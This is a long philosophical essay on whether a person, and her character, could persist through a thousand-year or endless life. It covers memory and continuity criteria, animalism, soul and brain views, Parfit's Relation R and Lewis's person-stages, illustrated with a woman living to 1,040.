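# Personal identity over very long lifespans, and whether a person's character could last through an unending life

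## The two questions: the same person, and the same character

Personal identity is the branch of philosophy that deals with what people are and what it takes for a person to continue to exist. Most of its literature covers lives of ordinary length, or imaginary operations such as brain transplants. Some philosophers have also considered lives that last a thousand years or never end, partly because many religions promise such a life and partly because some futurists expect medicine to provide one. Such a life raises two questions. The first is whether the person living it much later is the same person who began it, and the second is whether any of that person's original character remains.

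Suppose a woman lives to 1,040. At 40 she plays the viola, quarrels with officials on principle, adores her younger brother and is halfway through a history of her town. At 1,040 music bores her, and she cannot remember her brother or the town, both long gone. We can ask whether she is still the same person, and whether any of her earlier character remains. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

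### Identity and likeness

The word "same" has two senses. Two new coins from one mint look alike, but they are still two coins. This is qualitative likeness, and it comes in degrees. An oak is the same tree as the sapling it was a century ago, although it looks nothing like it did. This is numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing at two times, however much it has changed. As a matter of logic it has no degrees, since the sapling and the oak are either one tree or two. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the same distinction in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), using the example of pain. When people say that pain is the same in everyone, they mean that one man's pain resembles another's, since nobody can have the very pain that someone else has.

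Everyday speech blurs the distinction between being the same person and having the same character. Friends of a woman who has come through a war may say that she is a different person now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry points out, the remark presupposes that she still exists, since she is the one who has changed. Her friends mean that she has become a different sort of person. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) separates the literal reading of the phrase from the figurative one. If a woman of 40 literally becomes someone else over the next thousand years, she stops existing at some point and another person begins, whereas if she becomes someone else only figuratively, she is still alive at 1,040 but has changed a great deal.

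Immortality in the strict sense requires numerical identity, which means that the one who lives on must be the same person. The baseball player Babe Ruth lives on in the memory of his fans, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immortality* article does not count him as immortal unless someone can legitimately claim to be Babe Ruth. Surviving as the same person may still be less than people hope for. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom John Martin Fischer quotes in an essay for Big Questions Online, imagines himself at 969, with no memory of his childhood and none of his present compassion. Kagan is inclined to say, "It's me, but so what?"

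Two different people could also have the same character, at least in imagination. The Stanford entry describes a machine that scans a person in one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. The duplicate has the original's memories, tastes and temper, but she is a second person, who never climbed into the machine.

Philosophers call the conditions under which a thing goes on existing its persistence conditions. These vary with the kind of thing. A mass of matter, strictly speaking, is no longer the same mass once it loses a few grains, while a tree can replace nearly all its matter and survive. John Locke's seventeenth-century chapter on identity set the terms of the modern debate. Because persistence conditions vary in this way, he held that one must settle what a word such as "plant" or "person" stands for before asking what keeps such a thing the same, according to the Stanford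 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. Philosophers disagree about the conditions for persons. Some hold that a person lasts as long as a certain organism does, others that she lasts as long as a certain psychological relation holds, and a few that no informative conditions exist.

A person's character is what she is like, meaning her lasting dispositions, values, attachments and projects, as distinct from her passing moods and from the person who has them. Many people mean something close to this by "my identity", the properties they take to define them, but people can be wrong about themselves. A man who becomes convinced that he is Napoleon may count being an emperor among his defining properties, while his character may be that of a timid clerk.

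### Reid's officer

Memory is the obvious candidate for what makes the woman of 1,040 the same person as the woman of 40. According to the memory criterion, a past being is you if and only if you can now remember something she lived through, and a future being is you if and only if she will be able to remember something you are living through now. Many writers attribute the view to Locke, though it is uncertain whether he held it.

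Reid bases his objection on a story. A schoolboy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard in his first campaign and still remembers the flogging. As a general late in life, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

The young officer remembers what happened to the boy, so by the memory criterion the officer is the boy. The general remembers what the officer did, so the general is the officer. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C, so the general is the boy. But the general remembers nothing that happened to the boy, so by the same criterion he is not the boy. The criterion leads to this contradiction because direct memory is not transitive. A person can remember a day on which she remembered something she has since forgotten. Identity therefore cannot consist in direct memory.

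Reid concluded that memory is evidence of identity but plays no part in making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* illustrates his view with a woman who knows she was at her own graduation because she remembers being there, but who would have been there even if she had forgotten it. Reid also thought personal identity was simple and could not be analysed in other terms. We can accept his story of the officer without accepting that view, and in a very long life the general's condition would be normal. The woman of 1,040 might remember being 900, and at 900 she might have remembered being 750, but she might now remember nothing of her first century.

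### Connectedness and continuity

Defenders of a psychological account of persons replaced single memories with chains of memories. The general remembers the campaign, and the officer on that campaign remembered the flogging. On the amended account, this indirect link is enough to make the general the person who was flogged. But memory alone still leaves gaps. Nobody remembers dreamless sleep, so even on this account the person asleep last night would be someone else.

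The remedy was to admit more kinds of link. Derek Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) gave three examples of what he called direct relations: between a memory and the experience remembered, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of some lasting characteristic. On an account that the Stanford entry traces to Sydney Shoemaker, such links all involve the right sort of causal dependence, in which the later state of mind is as it is largely because of the earlier one. Most of a sleeper's beliefs persist through the night and cause her to hold the same beliefs in the morning, so her waking self is connected to her sleeping self.

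Psychological connectedness consists of these direct links between a person's mind at two times. The links may be many or few, strong or weak, so connectedness comes in degrees. Like memory, it is not transitive. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. It is transitive, because two such chains joined end to end make a longer one. Parfit (1973) illustrated the difference in *Later selves and moral principles*. Someone who cannot now recall a certain past day has no connection of memory with it, but she has continuity of memory with it if, on every day in between, she remembered the day before.

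Suppose that half of the memories, intentions and values the woman has at any age are gone a century later, and that half of the remainder goes in each century after that. She then keeps more than 99 per cent of them from one year to the next, so her continuity with the woman of 40 is complete. But after a thousand years only one part in 1,024 is left of what she had at 40, and her connectedness with that woman is close to nothing. Parfit reached the same conclusion in 1971 about an imaginary species that reproduces by dividing, in which distant enough members of a single line of descent may have no direct psychological relation to one another.

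Character is only one part of connectedness, and a person can keep one part while losing another. The woman might lose every memory of her first century but keep her habit of quarrelling with officials, or she might remember that century vividly but hold none of the values she had then. Resemblance is also not enough, because the links are causal. If she loses her love of music at 300 and acquires a new one at 900 for unrelated reasons, she is again like the woman of 40 in this respect, but her original love of music did not last.

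### Three lengths of life

People who argue about immortality often talk past one another because they have different kinds of life in mind, as John Danaher complained in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on immortality, for example, begins with the "indefinite continuation" of a person's existence, moves to "never-ending existence", and then lists medical technologies among the ways to achieve it. There are at least three lengths of life to distinguish.

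A life of several centuries is an ordinary life made longer. It still has a natural end and a definite amount of time to fill. The woman of 1,040 may be near the end of such a life.

A life without ageing has no natural end, but accident or violence can still end it. The writer Stephen Cave calls this medical immortality. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes Cave's report that the longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated in 2010 that such a life would last 5,775 years on average. Fischer, in his Big Questions Online essay, rounds this to six thousand and proposes to treat "living forever" as living that long. The figure depends on the assumed risks. Physics Van's *Mortality Stats* (2011), an answer on a University of Illinois question page, starts from a US rate of 60 accidental deaths per 100,000 people a year and reaches about 1,600 years.

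If a living person's chance of dying within the year, the hazard *h*, stays constant, they will live another 1/*h* years on average, and their chance of surviving another *t* years is about e^(−*ht*). An average of 5,775 years corresponds to about 17 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and at that hazard the woman of 40 has an 84 per cent chance of reaching 1,040. At the Physics Van's rate, her chance is about 55 per cent. In either case, if she reaches 1,040 she can expect as many further years as she could at 40, because her risk has not risen.

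Abolishing old age would not produce an endless life, because with a constant risk of death, however small, the chance of surviving *t* years falls towards zero as *t* grows. An endless life would require either invulnerability to every cause of death, which Cave calls true immortality, or unending luck. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call the second possibility "robust immortality", the life of someone who could die at any moment and never does. Danaher also distinguishes endless lives that the person may choose to stop from those she must go on living whether she wants to or not, as some traditional pictures of heaven and hell seem to require. Whether a life *could* end affects how urgent anything in it feels, but the important fact for whether a character lasts is that the life does not end.

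A result about one of these lengths need not hold for another. A reader who finishes one book a week would take about 19,000 years to read a library of a million books. If she does not age but can still die in other ways, she will very probably die with books unread. If she never dies, she will reach the last book and must then reread or stop. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin object that the library need not stay the same size, which is a fair reply but matters only for the reader who never dies.

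Inferences from shorter lives to longer ones are just as unsafe. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin judge that a fictional heroine who is weary of life at 337 is poor support for a rule about everyone, since three hundred years seem too few to exhaust all of a person's reasons for living, whatever may be true of an infinite life. Danaher makes a similar point about the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that human values depend on time being scarce. The argument concerns a life that cannot end, which is not what most advocates of life extension want. Similarly, a proof that no character can last for ever would leave open whether one could last six thousand years, and a character that seemed intact after a thousand years might still be wearing away too slowly for anyone to notice.

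Philosophers hold four positions on these questions. On the first, a person survives no matter what happens to their character. On the second, which owes most to Parfit and David Lewis, one long life contains many persons or selves. The third is Bernard Williams's view that a fixed character cannot fill an endless life, and the fourth is the reply from some of his critics that a character can last by changing in the right way. The disagreement depends on whether a remote future self deserves special concern, how stable character is in actual human lives, what effect small differences have over long periods, and whether a finite mind in endless time must repeat itself or grow beyond recognition.

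## The view that the person lasts whatever becomes of the character

Several theories of personal identity hold that a person's survival does not depend on her character. On any of them, the woman of 1,040 can be the same person as the woman of 40, even though she has lost her love of music, her attachment to her brother and her taste for quarrels. The theories differ over what has to continue instead, and therefore over what might end her existence during those thousand years.

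### The organism view

According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens* and lasts as long as that organism does. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Eric Olson, holds that a person survives if and only if her "purely animal functions" continue, including metabolism, breathing and blood circulation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism*, 2014). In a 2007 summary of his position, Olson describes a biological life as the process that takes in new matter, expels waste, fights infection and keeps the whole complicated structure running.

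Being a person is then only a phase in the organism's existence, as being a teenager is. A human animal enters the phase at around two, when it becomes rational and aware of itself, and it can leave the phase and still exist. If the woman fell into an irreversible vegetative state at 700, Olson would say that she still existed but was no longer a person. If she can survive losing her whole mind, she can survive losing her love of the viola. Olson thinks she would cease to exist when she died, but David Mackie and Michael Ayers, who are also animalists, disagree. For them an organism lasts while its parts keep enough of the organisation that made them fit for life, so she would exist for a while as a corpse, though people who hope to live a thousand years do not want that kind of survival.

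The main argument for animalism starts with the human animal in the woman's chair. That animal thinks, since it would be strange to say that porpoises think but human animals don't. The woman is the thinking being in her chair, so she is that animal. Olson argues in *An Argument for Animalism* that anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny that there are human animals, that they can think, or that we are the thinking things located where we are. The argument works at any age. Provided its life has not stopped, the animal in the chair at 1,040 is the one that sat there at 40, since a change in tastes does not make it a different animal.

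Sydney Shoemaker denies that animals think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that a mental state must have its typical effects in the being whose state it is. Pain, for example, tends to make the sufferer cry out. If surgeons moved a woman's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another skull, her present mental states would have their effects in the recipient, so the thinker must go with the cerebrum. No organism would move with it, so Shoemaker concludes that no organism thinks. This conclusion, which also applies to porpoises, is hard to accept.

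### Bodily and brain views

Noonan (2003) remarks in his textbook *Personal Identity* that almost everyone's first thought about the subject is that a person goes where her body goes. On this view, a later woman is the same person as an earlier one if and only if they have the same body, and a body can stay the same while its matter changes more or less gradually. Greene (2017) notes in *Value in Very Long Lives* that bodily criteria put no limit on how a person's psychology may change over time, so the relevant worry about a long life is how long a body can last. A woman could become cruel, devout or childish and still exist, but she could not survive a fire that reduced her body to ash.

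An imaginary operation has persuaded many philosophers that a person's survival depends on the brain rather than the whole body. Surgeons put Mr Brown's brain into Mr Robinson's empty skull, and the man who wakes up, "Brownson", has Robinson's body with Brown's memories and character. Most philosophers who have considered the case judge that Brownson is Brown, which suggests that a person lasts as long as her brain does. People can live on after losing much of one hemisphere, however, so Noonan requires only that enough of the brain survive to be the brain of a living person. The woman could then replace her heart, her limbs and even her skull, and would cease to exist only if her brain were destroyed.

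The brain view is hard to combine with the claim that character is irrelevant. People think Brown goes where his brain goes because it carries his memories and character, but Noonan describes a case in which it does not. A machine wipes Brown's brain and copies into it everything recorded in Robinson's, and surgeons then put Brown's brain into Robinson's skull. The man who wakes has Robinson's body, memories and character, and only the brain tissue is Brown's. If the tissue determines who he is, he is Brown, which few people would believe.

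An animalist can avoid this result by also rejecting the original verdict on Brownson, since on her view a brain transplant moves an organ from one animal to another, as a liver transplant does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a supporting example from Paul Snowdon. A tumour will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a healthy donated one, but the operation will destroy your memories, plans and preferences. It is not obvious that you would fail to survive, and perhaps the operation would save your life despite these terrible losses. Not all animalists take this view. Madden (2016), in *Human Persistence*, argues that animalism, developed in a natural way, supports the judgement that a person goes with her transplanted cerebrum.

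### The soul view

Swinburne (2009), in *Substance Dualism*, defends the older view that each of us has a body and a non-physical soul, and that the soul is the essential part. He imagines surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a different empty skull, with whatever extra tissue it needs. Both of the people who wake up will probably claim to be him, but they are two people, so they cannot both be him. Someone who knew what happened to every atom in his brain would still not know whether Swinburne was the one with the left half, the one with the right half, or neither. He concludes that his survival must be a fact about some non-physical part of him. He then imagines surgeons replacing one diseased hemisphere and later the other. He might survive that too, so he argues that he needs no particular piece of brain, and that the survival of his soul is both necessary and sufficient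 for his own.

Swinburne holds that he must have some mental life to exist, but need not have any of the particular thoughts, memories or traits he actually has. He could survive the divided-brain operation with a changed character and little memory, even if the other patient resembled his old self more closely. Nor would a perfect match of character be enough to make someone him. A person who watched, before the world existed, a film of every life in it, inner experiences included, would still not know whether any of those lives was going to be theirs. On this view the woman of 1,040 could be the same person as the woman of 40 even if they had only a soul in common, and only the loss of her soul, or of all capacity for consciousness, could end her. Swinburne allows that under the present laws of nature a soul may need a working brain, so his view does not guarantee a long life.

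Swinburne's argument requires a further fact about which patient is Swinburne, even after all the physical and mental facts are known. It will not persuade someone who thinks that the question has no answer in such a case and that we may describe the case as we like. Swinburne replies that whether he lives through an operation cannot be a matter of definition.

John Locke had a different objection, which an essay in the Boston Review retells. Suppose that the soul now in your body was once in the body of Socrates, though you remember nothing of Athens. Locke thought it plain that you would not be Socrates. The woman of 1,040 is related to the woman of 40 in much the same way. In *Plato, Aristotle and the question of self*, Swinburne (2024) treats memory, personality and brain tissue as only evidence of who someone is, so losing them does not settle whether the person has survived. To the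 complaint that we could then never be sure whose soul was whose, he replies that human beings are not omniscient. That is fair as far as it goes, but if a soul can carry any character, a new soul could take over the woman's mind one night at 500 and nobody would notice, including her. Her resemblance to herself from one year to the next is evidence of a single soul only if we already assume that souls are not replaced in this way.

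### Chain continuity

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century, Shoemaker among them, accept some version of the psychological view. On this view, a person lasts as long as an overlapping chain of strong psychological links connects her with her earlier self. Lasting character traits are among these links, but the person can still outlast her character, because the view requires strong links only between neighbouring parts of her life. It puts no limit on how different distant parts may be.

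Suppose again that she loses half of what is in her mind every century, so that she keeps about 99.3 per cent of it from each year to the next. If she had a million separate memories, habits and values at 40, she could expect to have about one of them at 2,040 and would almost certainly have none at 3,040. Continuity depends on the weakest link between one year and the next, which at this rate is 99.3 per cent however long she lives. The woman of ten million is therefore the same person as the woman of 40, although she has kept nothing that was in her mind at 40.

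A sudden break, such as a disease that destroyed most of her mind in a week, would end her even if nothing could kill her body. If the chance of such a break were one in ten thousand each year, the chain would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. Over an endless life a break would be almost certain, as a fatal accident is for anyone who can die.

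Copying is another danger, because two later people could each be continuous with the woman but could not both be her. Most defenders of the view therefore add that the chain must not branch. Read strictly, this condition is awkward for anyone who hopes to live long by keeping backups. If technicians copied her entire mental state into a second brain when she was 600, without harming her, and such copying counted as continuity, she would cease to exist. Robert Nozick proposed that a person is whichever later candidate continues her most closely. On his proposal, the woman would survive the making of an imperfect copy, but a perfect copy would tie with her. One could break the tie by pointing out that only one of them has her old body. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, asks why bodily continuity should matter to people who have said that a person can survive without it.

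### Replacing every part

On bodily and brain views, a person lasts only if a physical thing lasts, and physical things exchange their matter over long periods. Swinburne says most of the body's cells are replaced in about seven years, so the woman's would be replaced some 140 times between the ages of 40 and 1,040. The Boston Review essay compares this to a family house whose owners have repaired it so often that no original brick or beam remains. It is hard to say whether it is still the original house.

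Olson answers that a material thing can change all its parts but cannot change them all at once. Few atoms stay in a human being for long, but she survives because most of her matter at any moment was already there. On this view, nobody can send a dog by telegraph, because a message carries no matter. Swinburne accepts the principle for organisms, and adds that each new part must play roughly the role of the part it replaces.

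How gradual must the change be? Swinburne supposes, for the sake of argument, that a patient survives the replacement of both hemispheres only if the new right half works alongside the old left half for at least two minutes. He finds it absurd that a person's existence could consist in two minutes of contact rather than one. *Swinburne's New Soul* discusses another of his cases, in which surgeons replace a tenth of a brain each year for ten years, and each new part is integrated before the next operation. The matter is then entirely new, but the patient may well be the same person.

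Animalists can explain why the pace of replacement matters. An organism's life is a process that takes up new material and puts it to work, and a part must be in place for some time before the process has absorbed it. How long is vague, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap. Swinburne rejects vagueness about whether a person survives. He argues that if George could be 60 per cent one later person and 40 per cent another, and one of them had a happy life and the other a miserable one, George would have to expect a life partly happy and partly miserable, but neither later person has such a life. This is a good argument against degrees of identity, but it is weaker against an animalist who says that George either survives or does not, and that in a few borderline cases our word "survives" fails to settle which. Swinburne himself accepts that replacing one last neurone could end a person's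 existence, since small causes can have large effects, and someone who thinks personal identity depends on the brain can say the same.

Artificial parts are a harder case, because Olson holds that a biological organism could not become an inorganic machine. If doctors replaced the woman's worn-out organs with manufactured ones until nothing living was left, then on his view she died at some point, even if she kept talking throughout. Francescotti, in *Animalism with Psychology*, finds this hard to believe and develops an account on which we are animals but can survive the gradual, large-scale replacement of organic parts by inorganic ones. The disagreement hardly matters over a single century, but after ten centuries of repairs, whether the woman is still alive could depend on which view is right.

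### From any character to any other

Chain continuity has a similar difficulty with the contents of the mind. Suppose that a machine erases a man's memories, temperament and convictions overnight and gives him those of Guy Fawkes. By the psychological standard, the man is gone. Now suppose that the machine makes the same changes over four centuries, a few each year. Every link between neighbouring years is strong, so the man survives, although he ends up with the same mind as in the overnight case. A chain can run from any character to any other if the steps are small enough, so this standard for survival can seem too easy to meet.

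The view is more demanding than it looks, because the links must be causal and strong. A thousand sisters, each much like the next, do not form one long-lived woman, since no sister's mind grew out of another's. Friends do pick up one another's beliefs, but too few to make one friend continuous with another. Pace also matters, as it does for houses. A house remains the same house if its owners replace every brick over a century, but if they rebuild after a fire, they have a second house, even if it matches the first in every detail.

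The critic must also explain what happened to the original woman. If she existed at 40 and someone else exists at 1,040, then either she ceased to exist in some year, with no sign of a death and nobody mourning her, or more than one person was present at some time in what looked like a single life, as David Lewis held. Anyone who rejects both results must accept that the woman at 1,040 is the same person as the woman at 40.

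I think these replies show that chain continuity is a coherent account of existing over time, but they do less to preserve its original appeal. Its defenders chose psychological links because memories and character seem to matter so much to who we are, yet their theory allows every direct link to a person's early years to lapse. A complete change of mind doesn't raise this problem for animalists, because they never claimed that a person's survival depends on the mind.

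None of these theories, then, guarantees that a person's character will last. Suppose the woman of 40 learns for certain that she will be alive at 1,040. She can work out that an organism, a brain, a soul or an unbroken chain will have lasted until then, depending on which theory is true, but not whether she will still care about her brother or will have become one of the officials she used to quarrel with.

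## The view that one long life holds many persons or selves

The woman can reach 1,040 through a series of small changes that leave nothing of what she was like at 40. Derek Parfit and David Lewis both thought that the psychological links she loses along the way are a large part of what people want when they want to survive. Parfit accepted that one person could live the whole life, but he held that what matters in her survival gradually disappears as the links weaken, and that it might be better to describe her as a series of selves. Lewis instead held that the woman of 40 and the woman of 1,040 are two numerically distinct persons.

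### Relation R

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says that a person today and a person on some earlier day might have several thousand direct psychological connections, or only one. He thinks nobody can plausibly define exactly how many are enough for them to be the same person. But he proposes that there are enough if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He calls this strong connectedness, and psychological continuity is a chain in which every link must be strong in this sense.

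The test compares only one day with the next, so slow change never breaks the chain. Suppose an ordinary adult has 5,000 connections with who they were the day before. The woman then needs 2,500, so the chain would break only if she lost about half her mind overnight.

Parfit's account has several versions, which differ in the causes they allow. The narrow version allows only normal causes, but Parfit counts many causes of a change of character as normal. People change their characters deliberately, by growing older, or in response to what happens to them, and in all these cases he holds that there is continuity of character, even if the change is radical. He holds that there is none if someone tampers with a person's brain to produce a radical and unwanted change. A woman who became a devout and unmusical official over six centuries of ordinary experience would therefore have perfect continuity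 of character in this technical sense, though her old character would be gone.

Relation R is Parfit's name for psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause. He claims that this relation, rather than personal identity, is what matters in survival and, separately, that any cause will do. Suppose a scanner destroys a traveller on Earth and radios a record of all her cells to Mars, where a machine builds an exact replica. Parfit thinks that, whether or not the replica is the traveller, her prospects are about as good as if she had survived in the ordinary way.

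Parfit's main argument for putting Relation R before identity, which appeared in the 1971 paper, uses the same divided-brain operation as Swinburne's argument for the soul. The original man cannot be both of the people who wake up, and neither has a better claim to be him. But if only one half of his brain had survived, most of us would say that he had survived. His relation to each of the two people is just as close as in that case, and Parfit asks how "a double success" could be a failure. He compares regarding the operation as death to regarding a drug that would double one's years of life as death. If the argument works, a person can have everything worth having in survival without being identical to anyone in the future.

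The argument from division shows that Relation R can hold without identity. To show that what matters can also weaken, Parfit used the opposite case, fusion, in which two people grow into one while they are unconscious. The resulting person remembers both lives but cannot keep both characters whole. If one of the two always votes Labour and the other always votes Conservative, the person who wakes will be a floating voter. Parfit thought that this was neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive. One reason not to call it death is that fusion changes only some of a person's traits and desires, and many people welcome treatments that do that.

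Real lives contain the same mixture of fixed and fading relations. Connectedness comes in degrees, but identity does not, and neither does continuity if we count each link simply as strong enough or not. In 1973 Parfit compared this with kinship, where all our relatives are in one sense equally our relatives, but parents are closer than remote cousins. Similarly, the woman's tenth century is as much a part of her life as her first, but the connections between the two centuries may be very weak. Parfit called this the Complex View of personal identity and contrasted it with the Simple View, on which any future experience must be either wholly yours or not yours at all, whatever the connections are like. He suspected that most people implicitly hold the Simple View, even if they reject it when someone states it.

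How much the woman loses therefore depends on which part of Relation R matters more. If continuity matters more, she has everything at 1,040 that she could have wanted at 40. Parfit thought connectedness more important. In 1971 he said he had no space to argue for this in the case of human survival, though he found it obvious for his imaginary species that reproduces by dividing. Whether weaker connectedness also justifies less concern for one's future is a separate question.

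### Everlasting bodies

The last imaginary species in Parfit's 1971 paper is in a condition close to the woman's. Its members never divide or fuse. Their bodies last forever and gradually change in appearance, while their memories, intentions and traits extend only over limited periods. Every part of such a life is continuous with every other part. Parfit grants that this gives them a reason to think of themselves as immortal, but he thinks there is a better description.

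His reason concerns what listeners assume when a speaker says "I". If an ordinary woman says "I spent a year in Lisbon", they assume that she remembers some of the year, that she was then roughly the sort of person she is now, and perhaps that she is still carrying out some plan she made there. Among the everlasting beings, listeners could assume none of this, because the year might have been twenty thousand years ago. Parfit suggests that these beings use "I" only for the part of the life to which the speaker is most strongly connected. After a marked change of character or style of life, or a marked loss of memory, one of them would say, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self."

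He also offers terms for different degrees of connection to one's past selves. A speaker can refer to "my most recent self", "one of my earlier selves", "one of my distant selves" or, if she remembers only a few of that self's experiences, "hardly one of my past selves". Where no direct connection is left and only the chain remains, she can speak of "an ancestral self". At 1,040 the woman might call herself at 1,000 an earlier self and herself at 40 an ancestral self, much as she might speak of a great-great-grandmother.

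On Parfit's view, continuity unites a whole series of selves, as it unites a person, and strong connectedness unites each self within the series. He rejected the reading on which a long life contains many small, successive persons. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), he explained that he had not meant successive selves to be a new kind of object, any more than "Medieval England" is, and that he had not intended anyone to stop talking about persons. He left speakers to choose between "I" and "one of my future selves", and said that two people who chose differently would not disagree about any fact, provided they agreed that the chain of psychological connections existed.

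Parfit's best answer to the question of what the talk of selves adds is a story from the 1973 paper. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he does ask, and he tells her that he releases her from the promise.

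Normally the person who received a promise can waive it if he is of sound mind, and the husband's judgement is not clouded as an addict's might be. Yet the wife may understandably feel that the man in front of her cannot release her, because she made her promise to someone who is no longer there. Parfit thinks she may find it closer to the truth to say that she has obligations to two selves than that they are simply the same person.

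The case supports speaking of several selves in one life, but it also shows the limits of doing so. The young man has told his wife in advance which part of his character counts, so she can tell when he has lost it. In a thousand-year life with no such turning points, a woman at 500 and at 520 would use "I" for slightly different stretches of her life, and nobody could say where one self ended and the next began. The idea of successive selves could still be useful, just as historians find the term "Middle Ages" useful without being able to say exactly when the period began or ended.

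### How quickly connections could run out

Suppose the woman's connections with herself at 40 fade at a constant rate, with 98 per cent surviving each further year. The share left after *t* years is 0.98 to the power *t*. Half are left after about 34 years, 13 per cent after a century and 6 per cent after 137 years. After 1,000 years the share is less than two in a billion. Her million memories, habits and values would be down to the last one at about age 724, compared with about 2,040 when she lost half of them every century. Her continuity is still complete, because neighbouring days share more than 99.99 per cent of their connections and even neighbouring years share 98 per cent.

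A constant rate implies that every connection is equally fragile, which is unlikely. If nine connections in ten fade at 2 per cent a year and the tenth at only 0.1 per cent, the share that survives the early years is close to what a uniform 2 per cent rate would give, but the share that survives several centuries is much larger.

| Years after 40 | All fade at 2% a year | One in ten fades at 0.1% a year |
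|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 34 | 50% | 55% |
| 137 | 6% | 14% |
| 1,000 | under 0.000001% | 3.7% |

After 1,000 years, nearly everything the woman still has from the age of 40 belongs to the durable tenth. What she keeps therefore depends on her slowest-fading connections, and the average rate at which she forgets and changes is a poor guide to it. After 10,000 years she would have about five in a million of her original connections left, and only a connection that never faded could last through an endless life.

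Counting connections also ignores how much each one matters. If the durable tenth were her gait and the way she laced her boots, the 3.7 per cent of connections she kept would include nothing her brother would have recognised as her. If it were her loyalty and her temper, she might seem to have kept nearly everything. Parfit considers the strength of connections as well as their number, but he gives no rule for weighing a value against a habit.

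### Methuselah

Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity is what matters in survival, but he also agreed with Parfit that Relation R is what matters. Parfit had argued that both could not be right, since identity relates one thing to one thing and has no degrees, while Relation R can branch and weaken. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), Lewis replied that Parfit was wrong to compare them this way, because Relation R holds between short parts of persons and identity holds between whole persons.

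He calls the short parts person-stages. Lewis (1983) writes in *Philosophical Papers* that a stage is "a physical object, just as a person is". It walks, talks and thinks, and it has beliefs, a size and a location, but it begins to exist abruptly and soon abruptly stops. The woman's life is made up of stages as a game is made up of innings. Two stages that belong to the same person stand in what Lewis calls the I-relation. His central claim is that the I-relation and Relation R always hold between the same stages. If he is right, hoping that a future stage will belong to the same person as one's present stage is the same as hoping that it will stand in Relation R to one's present stage.

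On Lewis's account, all of a person's stages must stand in Relation R to one another. This condition alone is too weak, since it would also count the stages from someone's Tuesdays as a person, an example from a 2001 class handout on Lewis's paper. Lewis therefore adds that the set of stages must be maximal, meaning that no other stage could be added without including two that are unrelated. In a life of ordinary length, if every stage is sufficiently related to every other, the whole life is one maximal set and contains one person.

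Lewis then considers Methuselah, who in the Bible lives to 969. In Lewis's version new memories crowd out the old, so at 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and by 220 he has lost almost all of the opinions and character he had at 90. Lewis thinks philosophers should make it "literally true" that such a man becomes a different person after a century and a half or so. For simplicity, Lewis supposes that two of Methuselah's stages stand in Relation R exactly when they are no more than 137 years apart.

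The maximal sets are then stretches of exactly 137 years. One runs from birth to age 137, another runs from his first birthday to age 138, and one starts at every moment in between. A person cannot consist of everything related to a given stage, because those stages may not all be related to each other. The stage at his 300th birthday, for instance, is related to every stage from age 163 to 437, but the stages at 163 and 437 are 274 years apart.

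At the moment Methuselah turns 300, one person who began when he was 163 is about to end, and another is just beginning and will last until he is 437. A different person began at each moment in the 137 years between 163 and 300, and since time is continuous, there are infinitely many of them. All these persons share the stage of Methuselah that exists as he turns 300.

Nobody would count the guests like that, so Lewis distinguishes counting by identity from counting by identity-at-a-time. Two persons are identical-at-a-time if they both exist at that time and have the same stage then, though they may still be different persons because they have different stages at other times. When people ask how many are in the room, they count by identity-at-a-time, which gives one Methuselah. Lewis compares this to two roads that merge for a short stretch. A man who crosses where they have merged should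 be told he has one road to cross.

With the same cut-off, the theory implies that the persons who share the woman's stage at 40 all began between her birth and that day. The last of them therefore ends when she is 177, and none exists when she is 1,040. From her 137th birthday until 137 years before her death, some person ends and another begins at every moment, though no doctor could detect these changes.

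Philosophers disagree about whether stages exist. Lewis argued in 1983 that a stage could appear from nowhere and vanish, that another could follow it immediately, and that a whole world of such stages could match ours point by point in its local qualities and in what causes what. He concluded that such a world would be exactly like ours, so ours is a world of stages. A philosopher who thinks that a person is wholly present at each moment of her life will say that the matching world, unlike ours, has no people who last. Lewis did not expect such opponents to accept all of his premises.

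### Whose survival?

Parfit attacked Lewis's attempt to reconcile the theory with common sense. He thought the case of Methuselah more important but discussed division because it is simpler. On Lewis's account, two persons, Ann and Beth, existed before the operation that divided the brain and shared all their stages until then. If Ann's half of the brain fails soon after the operation while Beth lives for another forty years, Ann's stage before the operation still stands in Relation R to Beth's stages forty years later, so on his account Ann has what matters in survival. But those later stages are Beth's, and Parfit asked whether Beth was not "the wrong person". If Ann wants identity, she herself must still be alive then.

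The objection also applies to Methuselah. The person who began when Methuselah was 163 will end on Methuselah's 300th birthday. The day before, that person's current stage stands in Relation R to Methuselah's stages at age 400, so on Lewis's theory the person has what matters, even though that person has only one day left.

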